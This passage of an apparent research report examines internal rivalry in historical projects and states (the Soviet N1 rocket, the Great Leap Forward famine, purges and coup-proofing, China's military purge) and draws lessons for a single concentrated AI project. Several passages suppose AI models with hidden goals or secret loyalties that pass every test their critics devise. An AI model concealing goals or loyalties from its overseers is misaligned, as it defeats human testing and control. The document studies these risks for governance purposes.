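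Korolev had other reasons to economise. Money was short, the army saw no use for a moon rocket, and he feared that the Americans would get there first. Rivalry made these problems worse. Siddiqi notes that Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the best test facilities, so Kuznetsov had little access to them. If Glushko had cooperated, the N1 would have had more experienced engine builders and probably more testing, even without the full test stand.

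Some neglect of safety had nothing to do with the feud. Nikolai Pilyugin, who led the design of the N1's control system, refused to build the equipment for shutting down failing engines. Chertok found that contractors generally avoided emergency systems because they got no credit when the equipment worked and were blamed when a false alarm destroyed a rocket. This is closer to the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues observed in teams of AI agents.

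The rivalry shortened the promised schedules. In 1960 the government ordered the first version of the N1 for about 1963, and in 1961 it changed the date to 1965. Chertok says the chief designers themselves proposed deadlines they could not meet. An official who looked only at the plans would have seen a race, but the work was falling further behind schedule.

Competition also had some benefits. Korolev's search for an alternative to Glushko produced an unusually efficient engine, and an American company bought about three dozen of them in the 1990s. Rivals could also cooperate, as when Yangel gave up his own large rocket and agreed to build part of Korolev's lunar spacecraft. In 1966 the government tried to restrain the designers by requiring them to circulate a detailed technical plan before they approached the country's leaders. The head of an AI project could adopt a similar rule, so that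 a division could not win computer chips with a promise nobody else had examined.

### The launch pad explosion of 1960

On 24 October 1960, before the argument over the N1's engines had fully developed, one of Yangel's new R-16 missiles exploded on its pad in Kazakhstan. It was the deadliest accident of the Soviet missile programme and killed nearly 90 people, many of them through exposure to the missile's toxic propellants. The disaster is usually named after one of the dead, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces.

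The missile had developed electrical faults after it was fuelled. The safe course was to drain it and take it back for repair, but this would have caused a long delay. Crews instead worked on it on the pad, and an error in resetting the controls ignited the second stage above the full tanks of the first. Nedelin had been sitting a short distance from the missile, which made it awkward for anyone else to retreat to the bunker.

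Historians usually blame the schedule. Officials wanted a launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution, and Nedelin himself pressed the crews to finish. The external race lay behind this pressure, because the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles and needed one it could launch quickly. Yangel was also competing with Korolev, whose R-9 was meant to do the same job, and a successful flight would have strengthened Yangel's claim to the orders. The effect of this rivalry is the hardest to establish, because a single design bureau with the same commander and anniversary might have behaved in much the same way.

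The accident is also a reason not to rely on people's fear for their own safety to make them careful, since Nedelin took the risk even though his own life was at stake.

The deaths did not settle the later dispute about propellants either. Korolev objected that the propellants in Glushko's engines were toxic. Glushko answered that nobody had been poisoned where crews strictly followed the rules, and that leaks of liquid oxygen were more dangerous. Both were serious technical arguments, but each man found the greater danger in his opponent's design. An independent inspector would have had more reason than either man to ask how often tired crews with a deadline follow the rules.

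### Thor, Jupiter and Polaris

The American armed services also built rival missiles, with less disastrous results. In 1955 the Defense Department approved two with almost the same range, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. The Navy at first shared Jupiter, but left in late 1956 to develop the solid-fuelled Polaris because liquid fuel was dangerous aboard a submarine. By then the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, had ruled that only the Air Force would operate long-range missiles based on land, but the Army kept working on Jupiter. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened the public in October 1957, the government put both Thor and Jupiter into production. It had withdrawn both by 1963.

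Much of this duplication was waste, since one land-based missile would have been enough, but Michael Armacost defends the competition in *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969). Each service had engineers who understood the other's missile and a strong motive to point out its faults, so civilian leaders received better information than a single supplier would have given them. The Navy's need for its own weapon also led it to take solid fuel seriously, and its Polaris submarines, which an enemy could hardly find, became one of the most successful weapons of the Cold War.

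The services also exposed weak claims about the enemy. Around 1960, Air Force intelligence predicted many more Soviet intercontinental missiles than Army and Navy intelligence did. A large Soviet force would have justified more American bombers and missiles, most of which the Air Force would operate. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The Army and Navy had their own interest in a low estimate, but without their dissent the President would have seen only the high figure.

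Rivalry can give insiders a reason to leak secrets. In 1957 an Army colonel, John Nickerson, passed secret papers to people outside the government to defend the Army's Jupiter missile, and the Army court-martialled him. Other officials managed what their superiors saw. Harvey Sapolsky argues in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that the Navy's celebrated computerised planning system contributed little to the early work but impressed Congress and the Pentagon enough to keep them from interfering.

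The services often hurried. The Navy's Polaris missiles went to sea in November 1960, years ahead of their first schedule, though much of the acceleration was a response to Sputnik. It is harder to find cases where one service dropped an important precaution because another was catching up.

A single AI project might lack several conditions that helped the Americans. The services could appeal to Congress and the press, none of them could take over the state by finishing first, and the loser of a contract survived to compete again. They also tested weapons whose failures were usually visible. A rival AI division could criticise a colleague's model just as eagerly, but it might have nobody independent to tell, and a misaligned model might pass every test its critics could devise.

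### Working towards the Führer

The historian Ian Kershaw's essay *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) describes a more diffuse competition than that of the missile programmes, where officials at least wrote down what they wanted. Hitler disliked paperwork and routine meetings, and his cabinet met for the last time in 1938. He often made his general aims known without saying how to achieve them. Subordinates guessed what he would want and proposed it, and those who guessed boldly could gain power at the expense of rivals. Kershaw took his title from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an agriculture official, who said that everyone had a duty to work towards the Führer without waiting for orders.

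The Nazi murder of disabled children shows how an official seeking a larger role could turn one request into an organised programme of killing. Shortly before the Second World War, a father asked Hitler for permission to have his severely disabled baby killed. The petition reached Hitler's private chancellery, a minor office whose head, Philipp Bouhler, wanted a larger role. Hitler agreed to the killing and authorised the office to treat similar cases in the same way. Bouhler's staff organised the programme, kept it out of the hands of competing health officials, and later extended it to adults.

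In occupied Poland, Hitler told his regional governors to make their territories German within ten years and said that he would not ask about their methods. Arthur Greiser expelled and persecuted Poles under strict racial rules. Albert Forster, the neighbouring governor, registered large numbers of Poles as Germans with little checking, and could then report rapid success. Greiser complained to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that this was a fraud on the policy. Forster had saved time by lowering the standard for success, which is also the easiest way for an AI division to meet a safety target.

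Historians disagree about how much this competition explains. Those who stress Hitler's intentions argue that he had held his central aims since the 1920s and made the crucial decisions himself. Peter Longerich's biography portrays a ruler who intervened constantly and in detail, and who was often deliberately vague. Kershaw does not deny that Hitler was indispensable, since subordinates could anticipate his wishes only because they knew what he wanted. A further difficulty is that almost any radical act can be described as an attempt to please Hitler, even if the person responsible acted from conviction or greed.

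Much of the escalation in Nazi Germany began in peacetime, and no foreign rival drove the persecution of Jews or the killing of disabled children. Officials moved faster than their orders required, and courts and ministries that might have restrained them lost influence. Officials also kept work from rival offices, though mainly to protect their own jurisdiction. Officials under Mao competed to outdo each other in a similar way during the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous production campaign that began in 1958.

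But the rivals tried to outdo each other in whatever the ruler valued. If the leader of an AI project were known to value caution, division heads might compete to look careful, with ever longer lists of tests. They might still neglect risks the leader didn't understand, and they would hurry as soon as they sensed the leader had lost patience.

### What such cases can show

These cases are famous because of an explosion, a death, or the collapse of a state that opened its archives. Soviet design bureaus also competed to build aircraft, and most of those contests produced aircraft that few people outside the industry have read about. A sample chosen this way can show that internal rivalry can cause concealment and skipped tests, but not how often it does.

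The external race is an even greater obstacle to learning from these cases. Korolev, Yangel and the American services were all trying to catch up with a foreign enemy, and Beria's hydrogen bomb was a response to an American one. Only the Nazi case offers much evidence of insiders hurrying without an outside competitor, and it concerns persecution and murder, which involved no technical work that they could get wrong by hurrying.

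Comparing projects within one state removes some of these differences. Siddiqi contrasts the N1 with the Soviet atomic bomb project, which had almost unlimited resources and no domestic competitor until the late 1950s. The bomb project took four years from Beria's appointment in 1945 to its first successful test, whereas the N1 took nearly nine from its first decree to a failed launch. The bomb project's lack of rivals can explain only part of this difference, because it also had stolen American designs, Stalin's personal attention and a police chief in charge.

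The N1 is evidence that infighting can slow a project without making it safer. The feud over engines used up time and drove away the most experienced builders. By the time Korolev had to decide about the test stand, the rocket was already so late that he felt unable to ask for the years the stand would take, and he skipped the test.

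## Statistical studies of promotion contests and purges under one party

Single-party states give researchers much larger samples than a handful of famous cases, because thousands of officials hold the same kind of job at once and all depend on one leadership for promotion. Researchers have focused particularly on the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to quickly raise China's farm and industrial output. The famine that followed killed between 16 and 30 million people from 1959 to 1961.

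### Why false reports pay

Superiors often choose whom to promote by comparing officials of the same rank. Officials therefore gain by looking better than their peers, and falsifying a report is easier than improving a harvest.

Suppose two officials have equal harvests and compete for one post. If both report honestly, each has an even chance. If only one overstates the harvest, that official gets the post unless an inspector finds out. When the harm from the punishment equals the value of the post, overstating benefits the official on average as long as the chance of detection is below 25 per cent. When the harm is four times the value of the post, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

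Beijing was unlikely to detect false harvest figures in 1958. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, explain that it relied on the provinces for those figures. The state had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not reveal a shortage, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Mao also encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete over their economic results.

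The claims soon became absurd. On 8 June 1958, village officials in Henan province announced a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other provinces kept beating the record, and by 22 September Qinghai had claimed 64 tonnes. The highest claim for rice rose from 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September. Chinese rice farmers today average about 7. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 grain harvest, by amounts ranging from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong.

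Officials were competing in what they announced, but this doesn't prove that they lied to win promotion. They may have believed in the campaign, or feared what would happen if they reported an ordinary harvest. Mao gave them reason both to hope for promotion and to fear dismissal. He promoted Ke Qingshi, who supported the campaign, to the Politburo, while Henan's more cautious leader, Pan Fusheng, lost his post.

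### The dispute over promotion

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to isolate the effect of ambition by comparing provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members, one step below. Alternates had a realistic chance of promotion to full membership, which brought far greater privileges and power. The next step for full members was the Politburo, which few could hope to enter. If ambition drove the excesses of the campaign, alternates should have gone further than full members.

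The results seemed to confirm this. In provinces led by alternates, the state's excessive grain collection was about 3 per cent higher, and there were about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. In a province of 30 million, that would be about 33,000 more deaths a year. Kung and Chen concluded that career incentives explained the pattern better than ideology or personality.

These figures are no longer safe to use. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warn that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating indicators. The journal did not require authors to deposit their data in 2011, and Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the analysis on them. The notice is not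 a retraction, and it applies only to the 2011 article.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compares leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. These leaders should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in their behaviour is more likely to come from the rank itself. The gap in grain collection near the line was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members. However, China had only about thirty provinces and equivalent regions, so very few leaders can have been near the line.

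Kung also suggests why Mao promoted some low-ranking but radical full members shortly before the campaign. Full members had largely stopped competing because they saw little chance of rising further, and a few surprising promotions may have been meant to persuade the rest that zeal could get them promoted, so that they would start competing again. The head of an AI project could revive competition among division chiefs in the same way, by unexpectedly giving an aggressive one a seat on the board.

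The other paper, *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?* (2014) by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, compares political loyalty with career incentives as explanations for the radicalism of the Great Leap Forward. The difference matters for internal races because an ambitious official, who collects more grain so that a colleague doesn't get the promotion, would relax if the colleague withdrew, while a loyal follower of Mao would collect it anyway. It is hard to tell the two motives apart from an official's rank, because Mao could promote people for their loyalty, and leaders who owed their careers to him may have differed from the others long before 1958.

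It is also unclear whether results decide careers in China. In *Meritocracy or Patronage*, Su and Tao (2024) argue that leaders choose people through patronage because they need networks of followers to survive political struggles. Kostka and Yu (2015) found that few leading county officials rise to top posts in the municipality above them, which weakens the incentive to compete. Both studies concern a later period, but a promotion contest can make people hurry only if they think that results decide it and that they have a chance.

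Ambition therefore remains a plausible cause of the Great Leap's excesses, but the best-known estimate of its effect is no longer supported. The evidence that officials competed to exaggerate doesn't depend on that estimate, because newspapers of the time printed their claims.

### Officials who had seen a purge

The statistical evidence for fear is stronger than the evidence for ambition. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) studies the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which began in June 1957. Mao had just invited criticism of the party. When it was harsher than he expected, the party branded nearly half a million people "rightists" and took away their jobs and freedom. In the 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60 per cent of the victims on average. Criticism of the party's grain policy was one of the main grounds for accusation, so the remaining officials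 knew which opinions were dangerous when the Great Leap began a few months later.

For the two officials competing for one post, a purge makes honesty risky too. Suppose the punishment is four times as bad as the post is good, and inspectors catch 15 per cent of those who overstate. Honesty is then the better choice, with an expected value of half a post, compared with a quarter for overstating. But if a modest report also carries a 10 per cent chance of the same punishment, because it looks like doubt, the expected value of honesty falls to a twentieth of a post. Overstating is then the better choice, even though inspectors still catch the same share of those who do it.

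He and Wu took the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties from official local histories. The average was 180 per county. They compared how grain collection and death rates changed after 1957 in counties with many victims and counties with few. Because this method compares each county with its own past, lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results.

A county at the 25th percentile had 55 victims, and one at the 75th had 226. Going from 55 victims to 226 raised by 11 percentage points the chance that the state left people with less than 165 kilograms of grain each for the year, roughly a subsistence ration. It also raised the death rate in an average famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. The normal rate was between 10 and 13, so differences in the number of victims account for a modest part of the famine. But if the campaign frightened officials even in counties with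 few victims, comparing counties would miss that effect.

Several checks support the view that the purge worsened the famine. The result holds in counties where a new party secretary took over after the purge, so it cannot simply reflect zealous leaders who carried out both campaigns. Two earlier waves of repression unrelated to grain policy do not predict the famine's severity. He and Wu also compare counties on either side of the 1940s civil war front line. Counties the Communists captured later had about twice as many purge victims and about 22 per cent higher death rates in 1960.

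The border comparison implies a far stronger effect than the main comparison. This may be partly because it covers only 1960, the worst year of the famine. But late capture could also have affected the famine in other ways, for example through former Nationalist officials who kept their posts and had more to prove.

The evidence that the purge led to false reports is weaker than the evidence that it led to deaths. He and Wu collected 1,888 claims of record yields from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. The same increase in victims made a county only about 2 percentage points more likely to have such a claim in a given year, and this result is barely significant. The editors also chose which claims to print, so the printed claims are an imperfect measure of what officials reported.

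The purge made officials who feared the ruler compete with one another. Local authorities often had quotas of rightists to find, and they accused some people just to fill them. When a fixed number of people must be purged, an official's safety depends on seeming more loyal than colleagues. Everyone then has a reason to report more than their colleagues do, even if nobody wants a promotion.

### From a false report to a famine

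False harvest reports became deadly because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. It generally demanded 80 to 90 per cent of a county's surplus, which it calculated by subtracting local needs from the reported harvest.

Suppose a county harvests 100 units and needs 80 to feed its people, and the state takes 85 per cent of the reported surplus. If officials report the harvest honestly, the state takes 17 units and leaves 83, which is just enough. If they report 140, the apparent surplus is 60 and the state takes 51, leaving only 49. Even an overstatement of 4 per cent leaves people short. The sociologist Andrew Walder, whom He and Wu cite, estimates that national figures overstated the 1958 harvest by 88 per cent.

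An official who had announced a record harvest could not easily admit that the grain did not exist, because that would expose the lie and sound like opposition to Mao. Instead, officials accused farmers of hiding grain, searched their homes and withheld rations. Between 1957 and 1959 the harvest fell by 13 per cent while the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent.

Beijing then based new decisions on the false figures. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less grain, and the sown area fell by about 10 per cent in 1959. China also exported a record 4.16 million tonnes of grain that year.

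Fan and colleagues infer which levels of government knew about the famine from how each one used the grain it controlled. Provincial leaders controlled the grain that the state sold back to hungry villages, and by 1959 they were sending more of it where the famine was worst. The central government controlled transfers between provinces and did not adjust them to the famine until 1961. By then more than 14 million people had died, according to the paper's figures. Once national relief began, annual deaths fell from over ten million to about two million, even though villages had less grain left to eat in 1961 than in the previous three years.

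The inference could be wrong, because a government can know about a famine and still decide to feed its cities and honour its export contracts. If Beijing did know, its priorities explain more of the famine, and false reports less. But the sale of grain to the worst-hit villages is good evidence that provincial leaders knew, and Fan and colleagues find that these leaders kept reporting high yields in 1959.

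A famine of this kind could happen without rivalry or lies. Meng, Qian and Yared calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* that food production in 1959 was almost three times what people needed to survive. Regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is consistent with a rigid plan. Planners who could not easily gather new information or respond to it would take too much food from productive regions after a bad harvest, even if every official told the truth. The two explanations are compatible, and He and Wu still find an effect of the purge after allowing for each county's productivity.

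The same sequence could occur in an AI project. A division chief who fears dismissal reports that a new model can do the work of a hundred engineers. The director sets the next deadline on that assumption and moves staff elsewhere. The division must then cut something to meet the deadline, and safety tests are easier to cut than features the director will see. If the remaining tests find a fault, reporting it would also reveal why the division skipped the others.

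Exaggerated claims about a model's abilities would be easier to catch than exaggerated harvests were in 1958, because a director can try out a model within hours, whereas the harvests were spread over thousands of villages. But a claim that the model has no hidden goals is much harder to check. Regular testing by the centre might therefore stop divisions from exaggerating what their models can do, but not from exaggerating how safe the models are.

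### When purges produce caution

Purges can make officials cautious rather than zealous. Li and Manion (2022), in *Decline of Factions*, study how Chinese officials made appointments before and during a massive crackdown on corruption. They find that broad purges, which reach far below the top leadership, lead officials to take fewer risks, because mistakes become more likely and have worse consequences, and nobody is sure what will count as a mistake.

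This is compatible with the findings from 1957. The Anti-Rightist Campaign made a particular attitude dangerous, and officials could protect themselves by displaying the opposite one. In the later crackdown, extra zeal offered no protection. The effect of dismissals in an AI project may therefore depend on why staff think they happened. If the director dismisses three researchers who asked for more testing, the rest will probably stop asking. Dismissals after accidents may make the remaining staff more careful, though they may also lead them to hide accidents.

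Officials have also shown zeal after purges more recent than Mao's. In *Logic of Selective Repression*, a master's thesis covering 327 Chinese cities between 2011 and 2018, Zu (2020) found that officials were more likely to repress large labour protests after purges. Officials with a powerful patron reacted more strongly, apparently because they felt more threatened.

Rulers can also change what officials compete over. *Promoting City Leaders* examines 69 sets of rules for evaluating municipal leaders in China and finds that some localities had begun to give more weight to public welfare. An AI project could similarly add safety to its promotion rules. However, candidates could gain by inflating their safety scores, as officials could by inflating harvest figures, so the rule would help only if someone else did the scoring.

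### When rulers purge

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge their colleagues when the threat from them is low, rather than when they feel most threatened, because strong colleagues would respond to a purge with a coup. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours Musharraf's supporters had arrested Sharif and taken the main government buildings.

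In her model, officers decide whether to attempt a coup by comparing their chance of success now with their chance later. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance today but expect to recover and have a 40 per cent chance later. If the ruler purges enough of them to cut that later chance to 20 per cent, they gain nothing by acting now, so they accept the purge. A harsher purge would provoke them to act. If their chance is higher today than it will be later, they attempt a coup at once, even if the ruler has not purged them.

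To test this, Sudduth collected news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Purges took place in 320 of the 3,200 years these leaders spent in office. Leaders who came to power in a coup were at low risk of another coup at first, presumably because everyone had just seen how much support they had. They purged most in those early years, often removing people who had helped them. Leaders who took office in other ways faced the highest risk of a coup at the start and purged least then.

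More generally, purges were more common in years when a country's coup risk was lower than usual. That risk was estimated with a statistical model, so the evidence is less direct than it may seem. The study also does not show how the threat of a purge affected the officers' work.

If these findings carry over to AI, a director's allies would be in most danger just after helping the director win. AI could also make them less willing to wait. Sudduth's officers tolerate a moderate purge because they expect to recover, but engineers and guards whose jobs AI is taking over would expect to grow weaker every month. An ally whose chance of removing the director will fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would do better to act now. The director could offer such people money or posts, but Sudduth notes that bargains tend to fail when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

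Successful purges make later challenges less likely. Sudduth (2026) reports in *Double-Edged Swords*, an article on China, that military purges in the previous three years reduce the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove a leader by nearly 13 per cent. Since 2022, Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on the commission that commands China's armed forces. Such purges deprive the army of experienced commanders, and the remaining officers learn to tell the leader what he wants to hear.

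A foreign enemy can make rulers stop purging competent subordinates. Saddam Hussein routinely dismissed competent officers until he realised that he could lose power if he lost the war with Iran. He then began promoting officers on merit, and the Iraqi army improved quickly in 1987 and 1988. A group with concentrated AI power would have no enemy of similar strength, so its leader would have less reason to risk keeping competent people close. Ending the external race could therefore make purges inside the group more likely.

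### Dividing the forces that could remove a ruler

Instead of purging the army, a ruler can build other forces to offset it, such as a presidential guard or armed police, which political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018) tested its effects in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. Coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance are more likely to fail, but no less common. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

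The early danger arises because officers see that a rival will soon be able to stop them, and they resent losing money and status to it. In an AI project, a director who announced a second security team with its own AI systems might provoke the first team to act before the second was ready. A project that wanted two teams would therefore do better to create both at the start, when neither has anything to lose.

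Counterbalancing can also make a failed coup bloodier. *Will there be blood* (De Bruin 2019) reports that just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths. In an interview about her book (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*, 2021), De Bruin says that having several security forces makes an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. *Trading Coups for Civil War* (Powell 2014) finds more broadly that efforts to prevent coups raise the risk of civil war. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries at risk of civil war may also be the ones whose rulers most fear their armies. But the danger is plausible for AI, since two factions with separate systems could keep fighting where a single armed faction would have won quickly.

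Rulers thus have good reasons to keep their subordinates divided, and some do it deliberately. Whether this creates an internal race depends on what the subordinates must do to stay ahead. Mao compared officials by their reported output, which rewarded speed and exaggeration. A palace guard, by contrast, only has to be strong enough to resist the army, so it may watch the soldiers instead of trying to outgrow them. A ruler who fears both forces would also rather keep both small.

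AI could turn the second arrangement into something closer to the first. If a guard's strength depended mainly on how capable its AI was, a guard whose model was a year older than the army's might be useless against it. Each force would press for faster development to avoid falling behind the other, and the ruler would have to agree or let the balance between them fail.

Having both forces use the same model would remove this pressure, but it might also weaken or end the protection against a coup. De Bruin finds that counterbalancing works mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters. Copies of one AI model might all make the same choice about whether to resist, and any secret loyalty in the model would be present in both forces. A cautious ruler might therefore want a different team to train each force's model, which would bring parallel programmes back into a project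 that had merged them.

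## Rivalry inside today's AI companies and governments

In the past few years, provinces of one state, generals under one ruler and executives at one company have competed with each other while their organisations also competed with outsiders. None of these organisations holds concentrated AI power, so each case needs evidence of whether internal or external competition caused any hurry or concealment.

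### China's provinces and the rush to build

Chinese provinces compete for growth under a single party, as they did during the Great Leap Forward, and AI is now one of the industries they compete over. At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that officials who launch new projects always choose "the same few things": AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province should develop them. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) links the remark to worries about deflation at home and trade tensions abroad.

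In August, Zhang Kailin, an official at the state planning agency, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and said provinces should build on their own strengths instead of duplicating each other's efforts, Fortune reported. The government did not want to repeat the overcapacity that heavy investment had created in electric vehicles. Xi's rebuke had evidently not settled the matter, because four months after it, in November, Vice Premier He Lifeng was again warning provincial governments about wasteful duplication (Li, 2025, *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership*).

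It is unclear how much of the new capacity is redundant. Zhang did not say which part of the industry had too much investment. Fortune notes that data centre construction has been especially heavy around the world, and cites a Bloomberg analysis of plans by Chinese companies to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in China's western deserts. But that figure doesn't show how many of the chips would stand idle.

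Beijing regards AI as a critical area of competition with the United States, and this has encouraged public and private investment. However, Chinese provinces had crowded into electric vehicles in the same way as they have into AI, even though no country expected electric vehicles to make it dominant in the world. The crowding therefore seems to come largely from competition among the provinces, and it would probably continue if the American AI effort collapsed.

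The provinces are competing for investment and growth, and none of them could take over China by owning the most chips. They build in haste, but Beijing complained about waste, which is not evidence that anyone hid results or neglected safety. The duplication may even slow frontier AI, since chips scattered among thirty provinces are harder to use for one very large training run.

Beijing still wants some competition. The planning agency also promised more support for private companies that might produce a surprise like DeepSeek's powerful but cheap model in early 2025. The head of a single AI project might likewise keep a few rival teams, in case one finds something the others miss.

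### The purge of China's generals

The contest in China's high command is closer to a struggle for control, though not mainly over AI. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and had seven members in 2022. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into China's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, long seen as Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. In late August China's legislature removed both men from the state's version of the commission, leaving only two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled them on 21 September.

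The removals go far below the commission. *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022. Only 36 of these removals are official, so the total depends partly on unexplained absences. If the total is right, the purge has affected about 52 per cent of the 176 most senior positions.

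Besides Xi, the only remaining member of the commission is Zhang Shengmin, who oversaw the investigations of his former colleagues. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the party promoted him to the Politburo in October. When everyone is under suspicion, the investigator may be the safest person in the organisation, at least until the ruler begins to fear him too. Stalin had two of his police chiefs, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot. The official who monitors staff and AI systems in a single project could be in the same position, since a leader who relies on that official during a purge could see them as a threat afterwards.

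#### How far factions explain the purge

According to official documents quoted in The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026), Zhang Youxia and Liu "formed cliques and factions". This accusation, like the charges against Beria, comes from the winners, so it is weak evidence that the factions existed.

Career records offer a better test. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) examines 43 officers who fell between 2023 and December 2025. One popular theory is that an old guard around Zhang Youxia was fighting a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua, two other members of the commission, whom the party dismissed in October 2025. Wuthnow finds that 18 of the 43 had overlapped with He Weidong in the same command or region. Without knowing how many officers who kept their posts had also served with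 him, we can't tell whether 18 is unusually high. He Weidong's own political commissar was one who kept his post. Only four of the 43 had served in the army group where the clique supposedly began.

The order of the removals is also evidence against a fight between factions. Of the first 15 officers removed, 13 were associated with the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, or with the department that develops and buys weapons. In June 2024 Xi told senior officers to widen the fight against corruption, and 21 of the next 25 officers removed came from other parts of the armed forces. Wuthnow concludes that Xi mainly wanted to clean up the forces so that they would be ready for war by 2027.

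He thinks a struggle for power explains Zhang Youxia's fall better than it explains the others. Once He Weidong was gone, Zhang and Liu were the only members of the commission with experience commanding operations. Zhang may have become a threat without doing anything, because Xi had removed the people who balanced him. In the coalition model too, a purge can change which of the remaining members look dangerous.

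#### Slower contracts and delayed drills

The purge slowed weapons purchases. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, found that arms revenues at eight leading Chinese companies fell 10 per cent in 2024, as corruption allegations led to major contracts being delayed or cancelled. Revenue at Norinco, the main producer of weapons for land forces, fell 31 per cent.

Sales partly recovered the next year. *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026), a summary of the institute's newer figures by the Russian state agency Sputnik, gives growth of 3.2 per cent for China's eight companies and 7.7 per cent for Norinco. Over the two years, the group's revenue fell by roughly 7 per cent and Norinco's by about a quarter. Revenue is an imperfect guide to progress on new weapons, because a laboratory can keep working while the army delays its orders.

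The growth of China's nuclear arsenal is limited evidence about the purge's effects, because much of it could have come before the purge reached the Rocket Force in July 2023. Erickson (2025), in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*, cites a Pentagon estimate that China's stockpile rose from the low 200s of warheads around 2020 to the low 600s through 2024. According to StratNews Global, the International Institute for Strategic Studies expects the purge to do some harm in the near term but calls the effects "temporary" in a study.

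Military exercises show the disruption more directly. Bonny Lin, writing for CSIS, compares how long China's armed forces took to start a large exercise around Taiwan after an event that angered Beijing. They took three or four days in 2024, but 19 in April 2025, shortly after the regional commander's detention, and that drill was smaller and poorly organised. In December they took 12 days, but a newly appointed commander ran a larger and better exercise within a week of taking over. Lin acknowledges that politics may have caused some of the delay. Near the Indian border, where six senior officials fell from power in 2024 and 2025, exercises continued at about their usual rate.

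These effects mostly slow work down, which fits Li and Manion's finding that broad purges make officials cautious. New commanders also need time to learn their jobs. A purge might slow an AI project for the same reasons, though the project would need fewer experienced people if AI systems could fill the vacant jobs.

#### Bad news and the foreign enemy

The effect on honest reporting is harder to observe. Thomas Christensen, another CSIS contributor, suggests that some generals may have been removed because they doubted the forces could meet Xi's goals for 2027. If so, their successors have a strong incentive to tell him only good news. That would resemble what He and Wu found in counties after the 1957 purge. But Christensen is predicting how officers will behave, and outsiders can't compare the generals' private reports with the true state of the forces.

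Some officers may also have been removed for the opposite reason, because they hid faults. The first removals in the Rocket Force came amid rumours of faulty missiles. If Xi was punishing concealment, the remaining officers might learn to report problems sooner. Suyash Desai, writing about the Indian border, is similarly unsure whether frightened commanders would stage safe, scripted exercises or train harder to show their loyalty.

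The case also weakens the idea that a foreign enemy makes a ruler keep competent subordinates. Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few senior officers who had fought in a war, and Xi removed them while demanding readiness for a conflict over Taiwan. John Culver of the Brookings Institution thinks the purge has very little to do with the United States. Saddam Hussein changed course only when he realised he could lose a war he was already fighting. A foreign rival may therefore restrain a ruler only when defeat seems close. If so, ending the external race would remove a weaker safeguard than Saddam's example suggests.

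### Google's two laboratories

Google is a small example of a company that ran parallel AI programmes. It bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 while building up another group, Google Brain, in California. The two groups developed separate large language models. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the groups under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said combining their talent and computing power would significantly speed up the company's progress. The merged laboratory released its main model, Gemini, that December.

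The merger ended much of the duplication, but it was meant to speed up the work. This is consistent with Gan's result about shared frontiers, because Google's researchers now shared a frontier with each other but not with OpenAI. A national project that merged several laboratories might likewise speed up if China were still competing.

It is also unclear whether the rivalry between the two laboratories made either less careful, so the merger can't show whether ending such a rivalry improves safety.

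### The struggle for control of OpenAI

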